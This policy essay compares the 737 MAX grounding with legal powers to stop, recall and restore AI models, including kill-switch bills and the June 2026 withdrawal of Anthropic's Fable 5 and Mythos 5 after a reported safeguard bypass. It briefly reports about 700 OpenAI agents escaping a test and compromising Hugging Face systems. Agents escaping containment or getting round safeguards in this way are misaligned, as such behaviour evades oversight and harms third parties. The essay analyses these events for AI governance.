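Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a system capable of catastrophic harm to be slowed or shut down, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Perez adds that a defined incident would have to occur first and that the response would have to be proportionate. He calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running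 AI system.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the derivatives they controlled. But each developer would have set its own conditions for a shutdown, considering possible disruption to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a different power that Senate negotiators have worked on. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

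The House and Senate proposals would apply at different stages. A power to block releases would help only if testing found the danger before release, and the MAX had already passed its regulator's review. The Kill Switch Act would apply to models in use, but an official who learned of a serious flaw would have to wait for an incident before ordering a shutdown. Amodei's phrase "blocked or reversed" covers both stages but does not include a procedure for reversing a release.

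Courts can also block an order to stop using a technology. In a case Perez describes, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A federal judge blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An order against a single AI model would be less open to that objection, because copies of a model are more alike than drilling rigs are.

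Neither proposal was close to becoming law when last reported. The Kill Switch Act had one cosponsor and was before a House subcommittee in early October. The Senate negotiators had published no text by 14 September, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, had canceled a session to consider AI legislation before the August recess. The House bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

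### How a withdrawn model could return

Perez finds no instrument in force that specifies who may authorize a stopped AI system to return to service, or on what evidence. This is his strongest claim about the law, but the EU has parts of such a procedure. A company whose system breaks the AI Act can bring it into compliance, so the company has a standard to meet. The AI Office can order specific measures, and the company must describe how it carried them out. The Office can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them.

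Those steps resemble the corrections listed in an airworthiness directive, but they omit much of what happened between the MAX's grounding and its return. The Act does not provide for an independent test of the repair before a recalled system goes back into use. The standard is also unclear for a general-purpose model that the Commission recalls over a systemic risk, because the model may have complied with every specific rule.

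The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a stopped model's trained parameters and operating records. Investigators would need both to find out what went wrong, much as crash investigators needed the flight recorders after the two 737 MAX crashes.

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX did not include a procedure for returning the aircraft to service. The agency took twenty months to work out what Boeing had to fix. Italy's data protection authority likewise settled its conditions for restoring ChatGPT only after the service had gone offline. But the FAA already had engineers who could examine a repair, rules to judge it by, and the legal power to require it on every aircraft. AI regulators would have to put most of that in place after ordering a model withdrawn.

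## Does the comparison between aircraft and AI models hold?

The comparison holds for the order to stop, since a government can stop a hosted AI model faster than it can ground a fleet. It is weaker on evidence of danger, because AI harm is harder to count than crashes, and weakest on repair. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a useful case to compare with the 737 MAX because the models were withdrawn under an order and later returned to service.

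### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The US and UK governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

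Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

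Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

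Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown the company any harm resulting from it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

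Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including several of its own, could reproduce Fable 5's results, but the tests were its own and it was a party to the dispute. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff were less worried than its June order implied.

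On 26 June, Commerce let a set of approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again, though Lutnick could change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the specific technique in the report.

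| | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Reported bypass of safeguards, no harm shown |
| US legal basis | Emergency power over air safety | Export controls |
| Published reasons | Similarities between the crashes, in a public order | None from the government at first; Bloomberg published the private letter on 16 June |
| Reach of the US order | US airlines, and all flights in US territory | Foreign nationals everywhere; in practice, every user |
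| Condition for return | Approved repair, checks on each aircraft, pilot training | New classifier and commitments to the government |
| Duration | 616 days | 18 days, and one more to restore public access |

The FAA and the Commerce Department both acted on thin evidence. The FAA cited little more than a resemblance between two accidents, but the accidents were public, and dozens of other regulators could assess the resemblance themselves. In June 2026, outsiders had a private letter and two conflicting accounts of a test they had not seen. Members of the House asked Commerce on 18 June for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind its order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and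 did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis was also a poor fit. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied it to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the user receives answers but not the model's parameters. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework plausible but had doubts on the same point. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

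### Counting harm

An airliner crash is hard to miss, and the wreckage shows which type of aircraft was involved. Regulators also know roughly how much each type flies, so they can calculate its crash rate. Harm from AI often goes unnoticed, and regulators often don't know which model caused it or how much that model is used. For example, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants may harm thousands of people, none of whom can see the pattern.

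Even after a dramatic incident, it may not be clear which AI model caused it. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. During those days, a regulator with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which model to shut down.

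The broadest evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system comes from Perez, who used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answered a fixed set of questions about each of 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, he found no instance of anyone stopping the system.

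Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off a system in 34. An automatic cutoff worked in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have, much as the FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

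The incidents that most resemble an air crash are evidence against what looks like a strong case for giving regulators more power. Authority was the missing element in only 20% of cases where the harm was physical, and in only 14% of cases where systems acted with little supervision. Usually nobody had built a way to stop the system in time.

Another difference is that the study measures whether anyone interrupted a harm, while a grounding prevents the next one. Perez's rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one ran into a child counts as "no stop". A grounding is the same kind of withdrawal, since it comes too late for the passengers who have died but prevents another crash. The rule is hard to apply evenly, because Perez counts both the MAX grounding and Uber's suspension of driverless testing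 after a pedestrian's death as stops.

Other limits affect the numbers more directly. The database holds only reported incidents, so it is less likely to include systems that were stopped quietly and successfully. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share. The results are reasonable evidence that people seldom interrupt reported AI harms, but they don't measure the share of dangerous AI products that a regulator tried and failed to recall.

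Hosted models are in one way a better source of evidence than aircraft, because their providers can log every exchange. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data retention so it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. But the company holds those records, and there is no agreed scale for judging what they show. Anthropic has proposed a scale for bypasses that scores how much capability a technique unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The FAA had a numerical method for the MAX but no rule for turning its results into a decision, so a scale alone would not settle when to act.

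### Copies that nobody can call back

Regulators took eight days to ground 387 aircraft. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models from all users in one evening because every copy customers used ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot delete the copies other people have made, and an order to the developer stops only future downloads from its own site. A copied model is a set of files, without an airliner's size, registration or dependence on airports. Further training can also change a copy so much that an inspector would struggle to recognize it.

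Even when one company holds the only copies of a model, a regulator may be unable to confirm that they were deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez points out that the order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied.

Authorities can still make an open-weight model harder to use by acting against the cloud companies that run it or the sites that distribute it. That might end most casual use. It would do much less against a determined attacker with a private copy, who is often the person a recall order is meant to stop.

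Open-weight models also weaken the case for withdrawing hosted ones, because switching off a hosted model achieves little if a model that nobody can recall already has the same capability. One of the models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which published the parameters of earlier K2 models. This argument does not apply to capabilities that only the hosted model has.

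### What one country can do alone

In 2019 China could ban the MAX from its airspace without American consent, and a government can restrict a foreign AI service in much the same way. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and kept it running elsewhere.

Later cases follow that pattern. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The order did not cover DeepSeek's published models, which people in Italy could still download and run. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent.

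These governments acted quickly and without waiting for the developer's home country. But they controlled access only within their own borders, and users can get around a website block more easily than airlines can enter closed airspace. Courts disagree about whether to impose restrictions beyond their own borders. Perez contrasts Canada's Supreme Court, which upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, with the EU's Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

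An AI developer's home government has much more power over use abroad than an aircraft manufacturer's does. The FAA's order did not stop a Turkish airline from flying the MAX within Turkey. The Commerce Department's order ended access to Fable 5 in Turkey and everywhere else, and no foreign regulator could have restored it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* connects the episode with calls for countries to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

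### Repairing a model

Engineers could trace the MCAS fault to specific logic. They could then check the repair against the sensor readings from both accident flights.

A language model's behavior comes from billions of trained parameters, and there may be no single one to correct. Anthropic put a new filter around Fable 5 to block the reported technique. The MAX repair was partly similar, since it limited what MCAS could do after a sensor failed rather than trying to make sensors infallible. Aircraft and AI models differ more in what a test can prove. The FAA could require that the aircraft stay safe after any single failure, because engineers can list the parts that might fail. Nobody can list every prompt that might get around a safeguard, and Anthropic says that full resistance is probably impossible for any model.

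Attackers can also try again, which a broken sensor does not do on purpose. Suppose the filter stops exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The risk is probably much lower. The filter stops more than 99%, monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, and Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But a regulator judging the repair would need evidence on all of those points, which the headline percentage does not provide.

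The repair also made the model less useful, because the new filter wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. Regulators would have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a safer model. That question barely arose with MCAS, because the MAX could fly and land safely with the system switched off.

### The cost of stopping, and smaller measures

Withdrawing a model can remove protection as well as danger. Critics quoted by IAPP said the June order had "taken the best models away from defenders", the people who use AI to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more harm, especially if they had no substitute ready.

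Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous. The FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Perez describes what happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, when firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI agent halted halfway through moving money or changing a patient's records could leave things in a worse state than if it had finished, so an order might have to specify how to stop the agent as well as when.

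Many incidents would need less than a full withdrawal. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe responses ranging from restricting particular users or limiting how often they can use a model, to disabling a capability, to a complete shutdown. They wrote it for hosted models and warned that most of these limits cannot be enforced on open ones. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues similarly advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end an incident. Tesla's 2023 recall, for example, used an update to add driver alerts and restrictions to the Autosteer feature.

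Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the US has no proportionate remedies of this kind. The terms of the June order allowed Americans to keep their access, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no way to apply the order more narrowly. Partial measures therefore depend on controls that a developer has already built.

Measures short of grounding can also be a mistake. The FAA's directive of November 2018 kept the 737 MAX fleet flying on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. A smaller measure is a good choice only if there is evidence that it works.

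### Vague triggers and abuse of power

Some critics object to all shutdown powers, or at least to those proposed so far. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Two writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, are more worried about the government. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency happens. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

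The June episode lends weight to these objections. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over a separate dispute, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments (techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). These events show how a broad power can make voluntary cooperation nearly obligatory, though they don't prove that the order was retaliation.

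The usual reply is that a statute can define the trigger and let a court review the order. For this reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. The pending AI Kill Switch Act shows how this could help and how it could fail. Its possible triggers include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Thresholds this specific leave little room for interpretation. The Lion Air crash alone would have met them more than four months before the FAA grounded the MAX, but the Fable 5 bypass, which caused no known harm, would not have.

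But the bill also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model doing something risky that its developer did not intend. An official could plausibly apply that definition to almost any successful bypass, including the one reported in June.

Court review has a different weakness, which is that it is slow. After a court blocked its 2010 drilling ban, the Interior Department issued an equivalent one, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. Anthropic's models were available again before most lawsuits would have reached a first hearing. If an order lasts only weeks, narrow conditions for issuing it and a duty to publish reasons at the start would probably protect a company better than a court ruling months later.
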